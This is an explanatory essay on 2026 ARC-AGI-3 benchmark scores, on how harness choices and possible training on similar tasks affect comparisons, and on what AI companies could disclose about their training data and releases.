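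People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, the best models had more or less solved the test.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI did in July. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, and a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

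| | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup but trails it by 2 points with the adapter.

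ARC Prize said in response to OpenAI's July results that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products run them that way. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions and the adapter is better for finding out what a customer's model can do. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

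When OpenAI launched GPT-6, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the 99.9% score to the software around the model. That software explains only part of the improvement. On ARC Prize's own software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would exaggerate the improvement, but a 55-point rise on the same software is still very large.

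GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. With the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Such efficient learning is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence, at least within these games. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't call the model a general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

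Competitors in the foundation's annual contest have scored highly with much more modest equipment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for a compressed open model running on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tries short series of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. None of its weights were trained on the test games, although one of the selected entries used weights from reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't measure the model alone.

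ARC Prize's results also include striking residuals. These three models score similarly on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the player infers a rule from a few examples.

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Judged only by the ARC-AGI-2 column, these models seem about equally good at new problems. Some developers may have given their models a lot of practice on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which could explain the gap. But the games also require long memory and planning, which the puzzles don't, and the models may not all have used the same setup. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these matters most.

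Developers can also prepare their models for ARC-AGI-3, since 25 of its games are public and they can invent thousands more. The public games may not be very good practice for the hidden ones. ARC Prize mentions a contestant who found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard rank. Still, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it trained Astra on similar games.

A test can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score. ARC Prize is developing a fourth test for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will require models to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Outsiders will need a test like this to evaluate next year's models.

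### What companies could disclose

These tests can give an outsider strong evidence that a new version is more capable in general, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores does. But they can't show that users' conversations caused the improvement. A company may change the pre-training data, the reinforcement learning and the size of the model between versions, and the outsider sees only the combined effect.

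Outsiders also can't be sure that a task is unfamiliar to a model. The company's logs may contain 5,000 examples of a task that is new to the tester, so a narrow gain can look like transfer. Conversely, a critic can dismiss any good score by saying the model must have trained on something similar, and nobody can disprove this without the training data.

The most useful thing a company could publish is the result of an ablation on its user data, including the scores for the withheld kinds of request. It could do this without revealing anything users wrote.

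A rough breakdown of the user data would also help. If a company said that 30% of the conversations it trained on were about code, 20% about writing and almost none about chemistry, outsiders would know to look for transfer in chemistry. They could also better judge which tests are user-like before calculating residuals. If the company also gave the dates of the conversations, they would know which questions are fresh.

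Companies could search their training data for close matches to outsiders' test questions and publish the number they find. Testers with private questions could hand them over after the model was finished, too late for that version to be trained on them. Counting only exact matches would be much less informative, since a model can learn a template from questions that share little wording with the test.

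Release notes could separate changes to the weights from changes to the system prompt, tools, memory and reasoning time. Companies could also keep old versions available for longer, so that people can check claims of improvement. Reported scores need the same detail. ARC Prize warns that developers and other testers often use different questions and prompts, so their scores can't be compared directly. A dated record of scores would also help, since The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after it launched GPT-6.

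All of this would still depend on the company's honesty. An independent auditor with access to the training data could check the breakdown and repeat the search for matching questions, while keeping the conversations private.
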